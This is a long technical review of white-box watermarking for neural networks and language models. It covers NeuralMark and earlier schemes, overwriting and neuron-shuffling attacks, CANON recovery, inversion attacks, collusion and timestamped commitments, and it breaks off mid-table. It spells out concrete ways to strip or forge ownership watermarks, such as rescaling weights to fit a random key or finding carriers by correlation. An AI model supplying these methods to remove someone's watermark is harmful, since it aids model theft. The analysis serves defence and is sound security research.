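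The filter handles that attacker best. The overlap alone explains most of the result at $\lambda$ = 1,000. The Uchida scheme lost 46% of its bits at that setting, and an attack one-sixteenth as strong should flip about 6%. NeuralMark lost none, perhaps because its sums were already larger.

It's hard to tell how much of NeuralMark's advantage over the Uchida scheme comes from the filter's secret selection, because Yao and colleagues didn't test a version with pooling but no filter. They did compare four, six and eight filtering rounds, and the owner's detection rate stayed at 100% with all three as $\lambda$ increased.

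Other researchers also assume that the attacker uses the owner's method. *PathMark* (2026) watermarks language models that send each word through a few of many subnetworks, and its attacker embeds a new watermark in the same layers with the owner's technique. The attacker in *EmbTracker* (2026), a scheme for language models that several parties train together, also copies the owner's method. This is a natural first test, but a thief who wants to remove a watermark has no reason to stick to that method.

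### Disturbing the whole layer

A thief who wants to stop the owner's claim can change every weight in the marked layer. This changes all of the owner's carrier weights, however many filtering rounds the owner used. The remaining protection comes from pooling, which works only against random changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning already disturbs the whole layer. In one of several fine-tuning tests, Yao and colleagues retrained only the marked layer and a new output layer, at a learning rate of 0.001, and froze everything else. When they moved ResNet-18 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 this way, NeuralMark kept all its bits, while the Uchida scheme kept 70.31%, VoteMark 71.87% and GreedyMark 82.42%. Freezing the other layers would also leave a thief with a much less accurate model. The NeuralMark model reached only 49.77% accuracy, compared with 71.67% when the whole network could adapt.

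At higher learning rates, fine-tuning itself causes part of the damage in the overwriting tests. In the pooling tests, retraining at a learning rate of 0.01 broke eight of NeuralMark's bits without a second watermark and 20 with the attacker's watermark added. Both numbers come from single runs, but they suggest that a high learning rate can damage the watermark on its own, and the filter can't protect against that.

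The number of filtering rounds involves a trade-off. More rounds reduce the overlap but leave fewer weights in each average. In overwriting at a learning rate of 0.01, Yao and colleagues found these detection rates:

| Filtering rounds | Detection rate | Correct bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.18% | 236 | 91.58% |
| 6 | 94.92% | 243 | 91.64% |
| 8 | 89.84% | 230 | 90.48% |

They conclude that extra rounds help up to a point and then hurt because too few weights remain. That is plausible, but differences of six or seven bits between single runs could easily be chance. With eight rounds, the owner's claim survived by only three bits.

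The watermark probably fails at a learning rate not far above 0.01. Yao and colleagues tested no rates between 0.01, where the watermark survives, and 0.1, where it's gone. If the detection rate and the accuracy both change steadily between these points on a logarithmic scale, the detection rate crosses the threshold at a learning rate of about 0.012, where the accuracy would still be about 90%. The true curves may look quite different. The whole result depends on whether an attacker can remove the watermark from a model that still works, and a few more runs would settle this.

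The loss of accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1 may also be avoidable. When training a network from scratch, researchers usually start with a high rate and lower it later so that the weights can settle. The owner in these experiments used 0.01 for the first 100 passes and smaller values after that. If the attack followed the same schedule but started at 0.1, all 100 of its passes ran at that rate. An attacker could use 0.1 just long enough to erase the watermark, then lower the rate to recover the accuracy.

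A schedule like this produced an accurate model in the 2018 experiments. Nagai and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, cut it to a fifth of its current value after 60, 120 and 160 of 200 passes, and ended with test errors below 8% on CIFAR-10. They used a different network from the attack on NeuralMark and trained for twice as long. But an attacker who starts from a working model might still recover most of the accuracy in half as many passes. Nobody has reported testing this on NeuralMark.

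An attacker could also embed a watermark without a filter. They would divide the whole layer into 256 stretches of 9,216 weights each, average each stretch, and train a new watermark into those averages. The owner's filter picks weights fairly evenly along the row, so each of the owner's averages comes from roughly the same stretch as one of the attacker's. When the attacker's training shifts a whole stretch, pooling doesn't help because all the weights move together, and the owner's average shifts by the full amount instead of one-sixteenth of it.

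By this reasoning, NeuralMark would be about as exposed as a scheme without secret selection. The attacker needs to know only the layer, its order and the number of averages, and the owner can't expect to keep any of these secret. The attack would change 16 times as many weights as a filtered watermark, but it might not reduce the model's accuracy much. The attack on the Uchida scheme at $\lambda$ = 1,000 also changed every filter in the layer, and that model still reached 92.89% accuracy. After erasing the owner's watermark, the attacker could embed a second one with the proper filter, which would meet the full definition of a successful overwriting attack.

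Repeated filtered watermarks would spread the damage more slowly than the unfiltered version. Each new key selects a sixteenth of the layer, so 11 keys would reach about half of the owner's carrier weights, and 47 would reach about 95%. The unfiltered version also looks more efficient because the changes made by repeated filtered watermarks have unrelated directions and would partly cancel.

Random noise, by contrast, does little damage to a NeuralMark watermark, because pooling cancels most of it. Noise large enough to flip many bits would probably ruin the model. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, which developers often do to make models smaller, should also have little effect, as long as the rounding errors are unrelated to each other.

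*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) tests a language-model watermark more broadly, by adding noise to the component that chooses between subnetworks, removing rarely used subnetworks, and rounding the weights. The watermark was still readable when two common methods were used to round each weight to two bits. The NeuralMark experiments include random pruning and fine-tuning, but not rounding, added noise or an unfiltered watermark.

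### When both watermarks survive

The overwriting attacks on NeuralMark added the attacker's watermark without removing the owner's. At every value of $\lambda$, both watermarks had a detection rate of 100%, so each party could pass verification on the same model.

Both watermarks are more likely to survive when they overlap little, because each then interferes less with the other. Large models also have more room for both. In *EmbTracker*, the original watermark remained readable alongside the new one after the attack, which the paper attributes to the capacity of the language model. A verifier then needs evidence of which watermark came first to decide between the two ownership claims.

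## What can an attacker do who knows the whole scheme?

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the marked layer and the training data. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the watermark's length, the number of filtering rounds and the number of pooled averages should count as public too. An attacker could try the paper's usual settings first, then the few plausible alternatives.

Against an attacker who knows the whole scheme, security depends on keeping the key secret. The digest is sensitive too, because anyone who learns it can find the carrier weights without the key.

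An attacker who knows the rest of the scheme can remove the watermark in several ways without embedding a second one. The methods that use the least compute require no training.

### Rearranging the neurons

NeuralMark extracts its bits from weights at particular positions, but the order of a network's neurons doesn't affect what it computes. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Neuron A has incoming weights (0.5, −0.2) and neuron B has (−0.3, 0.4). The output is A's value times 1 plus B's value times 2. For the inputs (1, 1), A gives 0.3 and B gives 0.1, so the output is 0.5.

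Suppose the owner's watermark is 1001, so that one filtering round keeps the first and fourth weights in the row of incoming weights. None of these changes affects the output, for these inputs or any others:

| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Weights the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, −0.2, −0.3, 0.4 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| Swap A and B | −0.3, 0.4, 0.5, −0.2 | 2, 1 | −0.3, −0.2 |
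| Double A's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight | 1.0, −0.4, −0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 2 | 1.0, 0.4 |
| Split A into two copies that share its outgoing weight | 0.5, −0.2, 0.5, −0.2, −0.3, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, 2 | 0.5, −0.2 |
| Put an idle neuron in front | 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, −0.2, −0.3, 0.4 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.1, −0.2 |

Swapping the neurons moves the average of the kept weights from 0.45 to −0.25. If the owner pooled these weights into a single average, every extracted bit would flip.

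Shuffling the filters in a large layer should make about half the extracted bits wrong, which is close to chance. Each filter in the largest layers of ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights, so if the owner pools the layer into 256 averages, each average covers two filters. Shuffling the filters changes which ones are averaged together and which rows of the key the averages are matched with. An attacker can also shuffle the layer's inputs, but that alone is less certain to work. It moves weights around within each filter, so each average still covers the same two filters, and about one in 16 of the weights the owner now selects is still a carrier. The signal would be much weaker, but the bits depend only on signs, so some might still be read correctly.

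### Nine watermarks that failed

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, combined changes of this kind into an attack on nine published schemes, including the Uchida scheme, GreedyMark, DeepSigns and both early passport designs. The attack inserts "dummy neurons" that have no overall effect. Some come from splitting a real neuron, as in the table. Others form groups in which every neuron has the same incoming weights and the outgoing weights add up to zero, so their contributions cancel.

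The attacker then rescales and shuffles the neurons, and can also pad the filters, for example from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 weights. None of this requires training, data or knowledge of the watermark.

All nine models performed exactly as well as before. A network with the Uchida watermark kept its accuracy of 91.55% on CIFAR-10. Most of the verification procedures could not run because the enlarged layer no longer fitted the key, so Yan and colleagues added a step that removed the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes matched. Even then, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons was enough to make verification fail in most cases. It failed even though the tests accepted between 34% and 46% wrong bits, depending on the scheme. NeuralMark's threshold is stricter, allowing fewer than 12%.

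All nine verification procedures failed as published, but at least one has a simple repair. That scheme hides a QR code in the pattern of weights that the owner has pruned away, and Yan and colleagues found that it largely withstood the attack once the verifier corrected the size of the layer.

*A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness* treats neuron shuffling as a separate class of attack, similar to rotating or cropping a watermarked image. It reports tests of three existing watermarking methods on four networks, whose tasks included video coding. None of the methods withstood shuffling without an added countermeasure.

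Yan and colleagues also considered a defender who knew the attack in detail. Such a defender could merge neurons with proportional incoming weights and delete those with no effect. This removed all the dummy neurons, but verification still failed for all nine schemes because the defender couldn't recover the original scale of the weights. The remaining option was to restore the order and scale by comparing the suspect model with the original. An owner normally has the original, but the verifier then has to trust the copy that the owner supplies.

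### Restoring the layout with CANON

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, answered with a recovery procedure called CANON. It exploits a constraint that the attacker can't avoid. If the attacker changes a layer's outputs, every later layer that uses those outputs has to change to match. Suppose the old outputs $y$ can be computed from the new ones $y'$ as $y = My'$. A later layer with weights $W$ then needs the weights $WM$, because

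$$Wy = W(My') = (WM)\,y'$$

CANON looks for a matrix $M$ that undoes the attack at each layer:

1. It runs the suspect model on a set of test inputs and records when each channel is active and how strongly.
2. It groups channels that are active on exactly the same inputs, then checks within each group whether their values are proportional.
3. It adds up the outgoing weights of each proportional group, allowing for differences in scale. If the total is close to zero in every later layer, the group is a dummy and CANON deletes it. Otherwise, CANON merges the group into one channel.
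4. It rewrites all the later layers to match, including those where branches of the network join.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on four convolutional networks, nine watermarks and five versions of the attack, and reported complete recovery, usually in about ten seconds. CANON left the structure of unattacked models unchanged.

The complete recovery depends on a clean copy of the model, however. After removing the dummy neurons, the verifier matches each remaining channel to the most similar one in the clean copy. Jiang and colleagues also ran the watermark extraction without this matching step. These are the detection rates for ResNet-18 after an attack that mixed several kinds of dummy neuron with shuffling and rescaling:

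| Scheme | After the attack | Recovered with a clean copy | Recovered without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida scheme | 45.31% | 100% | 60.16% |
| GreedyMark | 57.03% | 100% | 50.00% |
| DeepSigns | 48.44% | 100% | 50.00% |
| Fan and colleagues' passports | 40.62% | 100% | 60.94% |
| Zhang and colleagues' passports | 53.12% | 100% | 60.94% |
| RIGA | 45.31% | 97.66% | 99.22% |

Without a clean copy, only RIGA recovers. Jiang and colleagues present these figures as a conservative fallback and attribute them to the shuffling and rescaling. In a further test that supports this explanation, the attacker added idle neurons without shuffling or rescaling, and CANON brought the Uchida scheme back to 100% on its own. But shuffling has no drawback for a real attacker, who therefore has no reason to leave it out.

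In these tests, the recovered weights matched the clean copy exactly, apart from order and scale. That match proves that one model is a copy of the other, so the watermark is not needed to prove this when a clean copy is available.

CANON also needs a network that performs the same sequence of operations for every input, and it doesn't carry its changes through attention or layer normalisation, which are standard parts of language models. The tests covered only convolutional networks and didn't include padded filters or a thief who fine-tunes the model after rearranging it. Fine-tuning would make the copies of a split neuron drift apart, but matching each filter to the most similar one in the owner's copy would probably still work if the fine-tuning was light.

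Neither Yan and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested NeuralMark. Yao and colleagues cite the 2023 attack but do not report testing NeuralMark against it. NeuralMark's vulnerability is therefore inferred from its position-based filter, though the inference is fairly safe.

### Why the clean copy must be trustworthy

If a verifier restores the layout from a claimant's copy, a forger can draw a genuinely random key, hash it, and then rearrange a stolen model until the key passes. The hash doesn't prevent this, because neither the key nor the digest changes. The forger then presents the rearranged model as the original and claims that the other party shuffled theirs.

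Rescaling alone would probably be enough. In a layer with 512 filters, the forger can choose 512 positive scale factors. Each pooled average is a weighted sum of these factors, so to get all 256 bits right, the forger must satisfy 256 linear inequalities in 512 positive unknowns. With a random key, such a system almost certainly has a solution, and standard software can find it quickly. The rescaled model computes exactly what the stolen one does, so it would pass a comparison that ignores order and scale. A clean copy is therefore useful only if the verifier knows that it existed before the claimant could have tailored it to a key.

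### Rearranging a language model

*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to permute all the weight matrices of a standard transformer language model without changing its function. The basic step is to reorder the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next in the same way. The attacker applies one reordering to the internal representation throughout the model, and to the weights of the normalisation layers.

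*SELF* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint for language models, describes a second change that mixes weights together. Attention compares two sets of vectors, the queries $XW_Q$ and the keys $XW_K$, and uses only the products between them. An attacker can pick any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W_Q$ with $W_QA$, and replace $W_K$ with $W_K(A^{-1})^\top$. The products stay the same:

$$(XW_QA)\big(XW_K(A^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top$$

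Some methods of encoding word order restrict the choice of $A$. Each new weight is a mixture of several old ones, so matching rows one by one can't restore the original. An owner with a clean copy could still solve for $A$ with ordinary linear algebra, but CANON doesn't do this.

### Finding the watermark by statistics

Rearrangement doesn't require the attacker to know where the watermark is. An attacker who wants to leave the structure unchanged can instead look for traces of the embedding in the weights. Li and colleagues describe how the Uchida scheme increases the variance of the weights, which can reveal that a model is marked and how long the watermark is.

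Yao and colleagues argue that NeuralMark is hard to detect because the weights have nearly the same distribution with and without it. They show the similarity with histograms for ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16. The same kind of comparison exposed the weaker key designs that Uchida and colleagues tried in 2017, one of which left a visible peak near 2.

But a matching weight histogram is weak evidence that a watermark is secret. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum trained a neural network to tell marked models from unmarked ones. Its accuracy was over 95% for the Uchida scheme. It was still over 90% for DeepSigns, which changed the distribution of the weights least, so the network must have used patterns that are hard to see by eye.

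For this detector, Wang and Kerschbaum assumed that the attacker knows the training data, the exact architecture and the marked layer, a threat model they called "overly strong". The attacker also has to train many example models. *DICTION* used 700 marked and 700 unmarked models to train a similar detector for LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, and did not try larger networks because of the cost. Training enough large language models to do the same would be infeasible.

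Wang and Kerschbaum's own scheme trains the marked network against such a detector, with an extra loss that penalises weights the detector recognises as marked. This cut the detector's accuracy to about 60% at most, compared with 50% for guessing. NeuralMark has no such step, and Yao and colleagues didn't test it against a trained detector.

For NeuralMark, finding the carrier weights matters more than detecting the watermark, because the threat model already assumes that the attacker knows the layer. A histogram ignores positions, so it can't show whether an attacker could find the carriers. An attacker might find them through a regular pattern in the filter, which repeats the same 256-bit digest along the layer. A weight that lines up with a 0 in any repetition is never a carrier.

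In the same ResNet-18 layer of 2,359,296 weights, with four filtering rounds and 256 averages, each average draws on a stretch of 9,216 weights. Each of the digest's 256 places occurs 36 times in a stretch. Only places with a 1 have carriers, which make up about one in eight of the weights there. Training shifts all the carriers in a stretch in the same direction, and the direction varies from stretch to stretch. If the attacker averages the 36 weights at each place in each stretch, these averages should rise and fall together across the 256 stretches for places with a 1.

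The effect could be large enough to see. Suppose that the embedding shifts the carriers by about one standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ordinary weights. The average at a place with a 1 then shifts by about $\sigma/8$, while random variation between weights contributes about $\sigma/6$. The correlation between two such places is

$$\frac{1/64}{1/64 + 1/36} \approx 0.36$$

Two unrelated places would typically show a correlation of about 0.06 by chance. The attacker could recover most of the digest by grouping the places that move together. The same shift would raise the standard deviation of the layer's weights by only about 3%, which is hard to notice in a histogram.

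An attacker who has the digest can compute the position of every carrier. They can erase the watermark by shifting the carriers in each stretch back to the average of the weights around them. This changes only about one-sixteenth of the layer and requires no training. They still can't forge the owner's claim, because the digest doesn't reveal the key.

This calculation treats the weights as independent, but weights in real layers have patterns, and Yao and colleagues don't report how far the carriers shift. A few experiments would show whether the attack works. Either way, the owner could easily fix the weakness by hashing the key into one string as long as the whole row instead of repeating 256 bits. The attacker would then have no repetitions to compare.

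### Comparing copies

An attacker with a second version of the model can compare the weights directly. This is realistic when a company fine-tunes a public model and watermarks the result. Subtracting the public weights from the stolen ones leaves only the changes from fine-tuning and the watermark. In the correlation test above, the random variation would then come from the fine-tuning changes, which are usually much smaller than the weights, so even a faint watermark might be detectable.

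Customers who each hold a differently marked copy can also work together. Suppose the owner trains one base model and changes only the carrier weights for each customer. Two customers who compare their copies can see exactly which weights differ. Three can take the middle value of each weight, which is the original value unless at least two of the watermarks use the same position. With four filtering rounds, this overlap occurs at only about 1% of positions. Averaging the copies would do less damage, because it reduces a shift to a half or a third of its size without changing its sign.

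An owner can avoid this problem by running NeuralMark's full training separately for each customer, because training runs from different random starting points produce weights that differ everywhere. But few owners could afford to do this for a large model.

Liu, Shin and Wang address this threat in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Their scheme, PPMoE, watermarks language models that choose among many subnetworks, called experts. The owner trains a set of small weight changes once, then adds a different combination to each customer's copy. A secret phrase in the prompt makes the marked model choose particular experts, and the pattern of choices reveals the customer's code.

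The codes are designed to survive collusion. Suppose one customer has the code 3102 and another has 3405. Their copies contain the same changes for the first and third symbols, so comparing the copies doesn't reveal those changes. The customers can blur the second and fourth symbols by averaging their copies, but the owner can still read the 3 and the 0. With a long enough random code, the symbols that survive identify at least one colluder. This works only up to a certain number of colluders, which depends on the length of the code and the number of customers.

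Liu, Shin and Wang also assume that the base weights and the secret phrases stay confidential, and that the owner releases only marked copies. This assumption can't hold for a company that builds on a public model, but it makes sense for one that never publishes its base model, since a thief who had the base weights would have no use for a marked copy.

### Showing the key to a verifier

To prove a claim with NeuralMark, the owner has to hand over the key, which also reveals the carrier weights. After one dispute, the watermark protects the owner's other copies only if nobody leaks the key. A thief who obtains it can calculate every sum and pick the bits closest to flipping. In a 256-bit watermark, 30 wrong bits are enough to defeat the claim, so the thief would need to make only small adjustments to the pooled averages.

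The owner could avoid the disclosure with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that one knows a secret with certain properties without revealing it. For NeuralMark, the owner would prove that they know a key whose digest matches the suspect model in at least 227 places. The proof would also have to hide the digest, because the digest reveals the carriers.

*ZKROWNN* (2023) built a proof of ownership of this kind with Groth16, a widely used proof system. The proofs are very small, so the owner has little to send to each verifier. The one-time setup and the generation of the proof take the most computation, and the file the owner needs to generate a proof grows with the amount of secret data. The tests ran on a 64-core desktop processor with 128 GB of memory. The setup also uses random values that would let anyone who kept them fake a proof, so someone other than the owner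 has to run it.

*Certified but Private* (2026) gives more recent figures, though for proofs about a network's behaviour rather than its ownership. For a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, generating a proof took 23 seconds and checking it took one second. Generating the proof took 58 seconds when the network used sigmoid functions. A watermark proof could leave out the sigmoid because it doesn't affect the extracted bits.

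NeuralMark's hash would make such a proof computationally intensive. A key with 256 × 256 entries of 32 bits each takes up 262,144 bytes, and SHAKE256 processes its input in blocks of 136 bytes, so the proof has to cover 1,928 blocks. Each block involves 38,400 logical AND operations, which makes about 74 million in total, and most proof systems handle these operations inefficiently. Multiplying the averages by the key takes only 65,536 multiplications. The proof would also have to include all 2.4 million weights in the layer, because leaving any out would show that they are not carriers. A hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs would reduce the computation considerably.

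A zero-knowledge proof that hides the key also hides any sign that someone designed the key to pass. In the Uchida scheme, a forger could flip the columns of a random key and then give a valid zero-knowledge proof of knowing it. The proof is only as reliable as the rule that stops claimants from designing keys, and NeuralMark's rule has a gap when the claimant can submit any matrix. Deriving the key from a short seed would close that gap, but the proof would then have to cover the generation of the whole matrix.

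A simpler precaution is to embed several watermarks with unrelated keys, ideally in different layers, and reveal one per dispute. This limits the damage from each disclosure, but the owner eventually runs out of keys.

### Distillation

A thief can also use distillation, which means training a new network, the student, to reproduce the stolen network's outputs, and then discard the stolen weights. The student usually starts from random weights and may have a different architecture, so it contains nothing for the owner's key to match, and the expected detection rate is near 50%.

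No improvement to the filter or the hash can prevent an attacker from removing the watermark by distillation. The student learns only from the original model's outputs, and embedding a parameter watermark leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum accept the same limit for every watermark that has to be read from the weights and doesn't affect accuracy.

The main protection is that distillation requires a lot of resources. Yan and colleagues point out that it takes substantial training and usually a suitable dataset. Liu, Shin and Wang assume that a thief lacks the resources to do it on a large scale, and Yao and colleagues' limit on computing power has a similar effect. This assumption is doubtful for small image networks, because an attacker who has the original training data and can run 100 passes over it, as in the overwriting tests on NeuralMark, could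 probably distil a usable ResNet-18.

*Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a watermark that survives distillation. The scheme looks for directions in the model's internal workings that stay stable when someone compresses the model, and places the watermark there rather than in weights chosen by position. For the watermark to reach the student model, distillation must pass on some trace of those directions, through the outputs, the internal values that the student learns to imitate, or the weights it starts from. Distillation passes on no such trace of a watermark that exists only in the positions of certain weights.

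## What can registration and timestamps settle that the weights cannot?

When an attacker adds a second watermark without erasing the first, as in the overwriting tests on NeuralMark, both keys match the weights, but the weights do not show which party marked the model first.

### Asking for a copy with one mark

Yao and colleagues argue that the verifier can settle an ownership dispute by asking each party for a copy that carries only their own mark. The owner can supply the model as it was before the theft. The thief would have to train a model from scratch, because every version made from the stolen model still contains the owner's mark.

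This works under two conditions:

- The thief can't make the owner's mark unreadable.
- The thief can't find a key that already works on the owner's copy.

Shuffling the neurons breaks the condition on readability. A thief can shuffle the stolen model's neurons, train their own mark into it, and submit a copy on which only their key works. Only the owner's key works on the owner's copy, so the test ends in a tie. The verifier could try to break the tie by matching up the neurons of the two copies, which would make the owner's mark readable in the thief's copy. But if the thief has rescaled the stolen model to fit a random key, that key also works on the owner's copy once the verifier converts it to the thief's layout, so the tie remains.

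### The inversion attack

Researchers on image watermarks knew in the 1990s that a thief might find a key that works on the owner's copy. *Can Invisible Watermarks Resolve Rightful Ownerships?*, an IBM research report, introduced what became known as the inversion attack. In Li and Chang's description, Alice adds a secret watermark to her picture and publishes the result. Bob makes up his own watermark, subtracts it from the published picture, and presents what remains as his original.

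Suppose the picture has four pixels. Alice's mark is (1, 1, −1, −1) and Bob's is (1, −1, 1, −1). To test a claim, the verifier subtracts the claimant's original from a picture, multiplies the difference by the claimant's mark pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. A total of 4 means the mark is present at full strength.

| | Pixels | Score for Alice's mark | Score for Bob's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
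| Alice's original | 50, 80, 60, 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Published picture | 51, 81, 59, 89 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob's fake original | 50, 82, 58, 90 | 4 | 0 |

Alice and Bob can make the same claim, because each has an original that lacks their own mark and contains the other's, even though Bob had never seen Alice's original. Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998), in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, concluded from attacks like this that watermarks alone can't settle ownership in certain applications. A watermark that is harder to remove doesn't help, since Bob leaves Alice's mark in place. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja, in *Digital Image Watermarking*, make the same point about marks that nobody can erase.

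The attack also applies to the Uchida scheme. The thief solves for a key that extracts their mark from the stolen model, then adjusts the carrier weights slightly until that mark disappears, and presents the result as the unmarked original. The owner's released model contains both the owner's mark and the thief's. An owner who trained the watermark in from the start, as in the NeuralMark experiments, has no unmarked original to show.

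Craver and his co-authors responded by deriving the watermark from a hash of the original, but *Watermarking schemes provably secure against copy and ambiguity attacks* reports that others broke both their systems. Adelsbach and Sadeghi's *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* adds that nobody had proved that stopping inversion would be enough to settle disputes.

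Li and Chang's seed-based watermarks provably resist inversion, but Li and Memon (2007), in *Practical Security of Non-Invertible Watermarking Schemes*, caution that the proof restricts the scheme's settings in ways that need more analysis in practice. Even a scheme that fully resists inversion only stops Bob from finding a mark already there, and he can still add a new one.

### Two claims on a language model

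*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses both strategies. The scheme changes 50 rows of the table that turns each token into a vector. For each row, the owner has a secret rearrangement of the entries and adjusts the row until its product with a matrix is close to zero. The matrix comes from the model's attention weights and is designed to survive rearrangement of the model. To test a claim, the verifier compares each product with those from random rearrangements. In one setting, a row matches if it ranks among the best 20%, and a claim needs 30 matching rows.

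A thief who adds a second mark has to pick rows at random. Llama 3, one of the three models tested, has about 128,000 rows, so two random sets of 50 rows overlap only about one time in 50, and the owner's mark survives. A thief who instead works backwards to a supposed original also leaves the owner's mark in it. Guo and colleagues conclude, without testing it experimentally, that only the owner can show both an unmarked original and a copy with a single mark.

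Their answer to the added mark is sound as long as the thief has no other way to remove the owner's mark. Their answer to the fake original covers only half of the inversion attack, because they don't consider whether the thief's mark could also appear in the owner's original.

The detection rule suggests that it could. One random rearrangement in five ranks among the best 20%, so a thief who searches row by row needs about 250 tries to find a key that matches on 50 rows. In the basic version of the scheme, embedding the owner's mark changes only the owner's rows, so the thief's key should work just as well on the unmarked original. The thief can then alter the 50 rows their key uses to make a fake original that lacks the thief's mark, which puts the two parties in the position of Alice and Bob.

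The verifier could make claimants derive all the rearrangements from one seed. By Guo and colleagues' formula, a random key would then have about a 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of passing. That is low enough to tell 100,000 customers apart, but a thief would need only about 1.4 billion tries on average to find a key that passes.

### Why an earlier date defeats forging

Adelsbach and Sadeghi define the author of a disputed work as the person who created the earliest work that the disputed one resembles, so authorship depends partly on dates.

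Liu and Zhang apply this to models. Each owner publishes a dated commitment to their identity, their model and their evidence. A judge accepts an accusation only if all of these checks succeed:

- The evidence works on the accuser's own model.
- The evidence works on the suspect model.
- The material that the accuser reveals matches their commitment.
- The accuser's commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

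A forger needs the finished weights before they can fit a key to them. Suppose the owner commits on 1 March and releases the model on 10 March. A thief who downloads it that day and solves for a key within a minute still registers the key nine days after the owner's commitment, and more computing power doesn't change this. The owner's earlier date also defeats claims based on a second watermark, a fake original or a rescaled copy, since the thief makes all of them from the stolen weights.

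A registration date proves who registered first, which is good evidence of who trained the model only if the owner registered before anyone else got hold of it. Otherwise, an employee who copied the weights could register them first and win a dispute. Adelsbach and Sadeghi found this weakness in earlier schemes for settling disputes, which didn't guarantee that the winner was the real author.

### A commitment step by step

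*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a commitment in detail. It watermarks spiking neural networks, in which each neuron builds up charge and fires on reaching a threshold. Each bit of the watermark depends on whether a chosen neuron is above or below its threshold at a chosen moment while the network processes a secret input. The mark is therefore in the network's internal activity, but the same commitment would work for NeuralMark.

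The paper's own forging test shows why its watermark needs a registration or timestamp. On a network without a watermark, a random key matched 13 of 32 bits, but a claimant who inspected the network and then chose the neurons and bits to fit it matched all 32.

The commitment works as follows:

1. The owner draws a random key $K$, which consists of the secret input, the list of neurons and moments, and the watermark bits.
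2. The owner trains the watermark into the model and computes $h_M$, the hash of the finished model file.
3. The owner hashes the key together with an owner identifier, a release identifier and $h_M$:

$$c = H\big(\text{tag} \,\|\, \mathrm{Enc}(K) \,\|\, \mathrm{Enc}(id_{\text{owner}}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Enc}(id_{\text{release}}) \,\|\, h_M\big)$$

4. The owner sends $c$ to an outside timestamp service and only then releases the model.
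5. In a dispute, the owner reveals everything that went into $c$. The verifier recomputes the hash, checks that its date is earlier than the suspect model's release, and tests the key on the suspect model.

The tag is a fixed label that distinguishes these hashes from hashes made for other purposes. Enc records the length of each item. Without the lengths, the owner "Ann" with release "a1" and the owner "Anna" with release "1" would both produce "Anna1", so the same commitment would match both owners.

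Publishing $c$ doesn't reveal the key, because the key contains at least 128 bits of randomness, too many to guess. The owner can't substitute a different key later, since that would require finding two inputs with the same hash. Cryptographers call these properties "hiding" and "binding".

A registered hash of the model file can prove that the owner's reference copy existed on the registered date, but it won't match a thief's copy if the thief has changed even one weight. Riaño and colleagues shuffled the neurons in 20 watermarked copies of SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 215 million weights. On average, only 33 of the watermark's 64 bits matched, and all 20 ownership claims failed. After the team matched the neurons to those of the originally released copies, the average rose to 59 bits and all 20 claims passed. The early date of its hash makes a reference copy safe to use for matching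 neurons in this way.

The owner also doesn't have to show anyone the unmarked original, whereas Guo and colleagues' test requires it. An attacker who obtains the original can use it to damage the watermark. When Riaño and colleagues gave an attacker the exact model from just before watermarking, the attacker could find the weights that had changed most and restore them. Restoring 0.1% of the weights raised the share of wrong watermark bits from 12% to 25%, with almost no effect on the model's performance.

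A timestamp service needs to receive only $c$. Under the Time-Stamp Protocol, an internet specification from 2001, the owner sends a hash, and the service returns it with the time and a digital signature. Liu and Zhang still call timestamping a strong assumption, because it requires a trusted third party or a blockchain, and they knew of no existing model that had a timestamp.

### Owner text in NeuralMark

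NeuralMark's optional text, which the owner hashes together with the key, resembles a commitment when it names the owner. A thief who obtains the key can't replace the name with their own, because the new text would produce an unrelated watermark. But the text doesn't prove a date, because a forger in 2027 could write "1 March 2026" in it.

| | Owner text in NeuralMark | Commitment in MeMark |
|---|---|---|
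| When the owner computes the hash | Before training | After training, before release |
| What the hash covers | Key and text | Key, owner, release and finished model |
| Where the hash goes | Into the weights | To a timestamp service |
| Proves a date | No | Yes |
| Ties the name to the bits in the weights | Yes | No |

The NeuralMark hash can't cover the finished model, because the owner needs the watermark before training starts. But it works well with registration, since an owner could train in a watermark that depends on their name, then register a commitment to the key, the text and the model file.

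### False claims that come before the model

A dishonest accuser can get around a timestamp by registering evidence first and then waiting for someone else to train a model that matches it. Liu and Zhang showed that this attack works against watermarks that consist of a model's answers to chosen inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, for example, the owner trains the model to give particular wrong answers to a set of images, and a suspect model that gives the same wrong answers counts as stolen.

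The accuser doesn't train in any wrong answers. They train several ordinary models and alter 100 images slightly until all of these models misclassify them. Such images tend to fool other models too, including ones that the accuser has never seen. These are the results for that scheme when the accuser's and the suspect's models had different designs and training data:

| Suspect model | Wrong answers that match | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
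|---|---|---|---|
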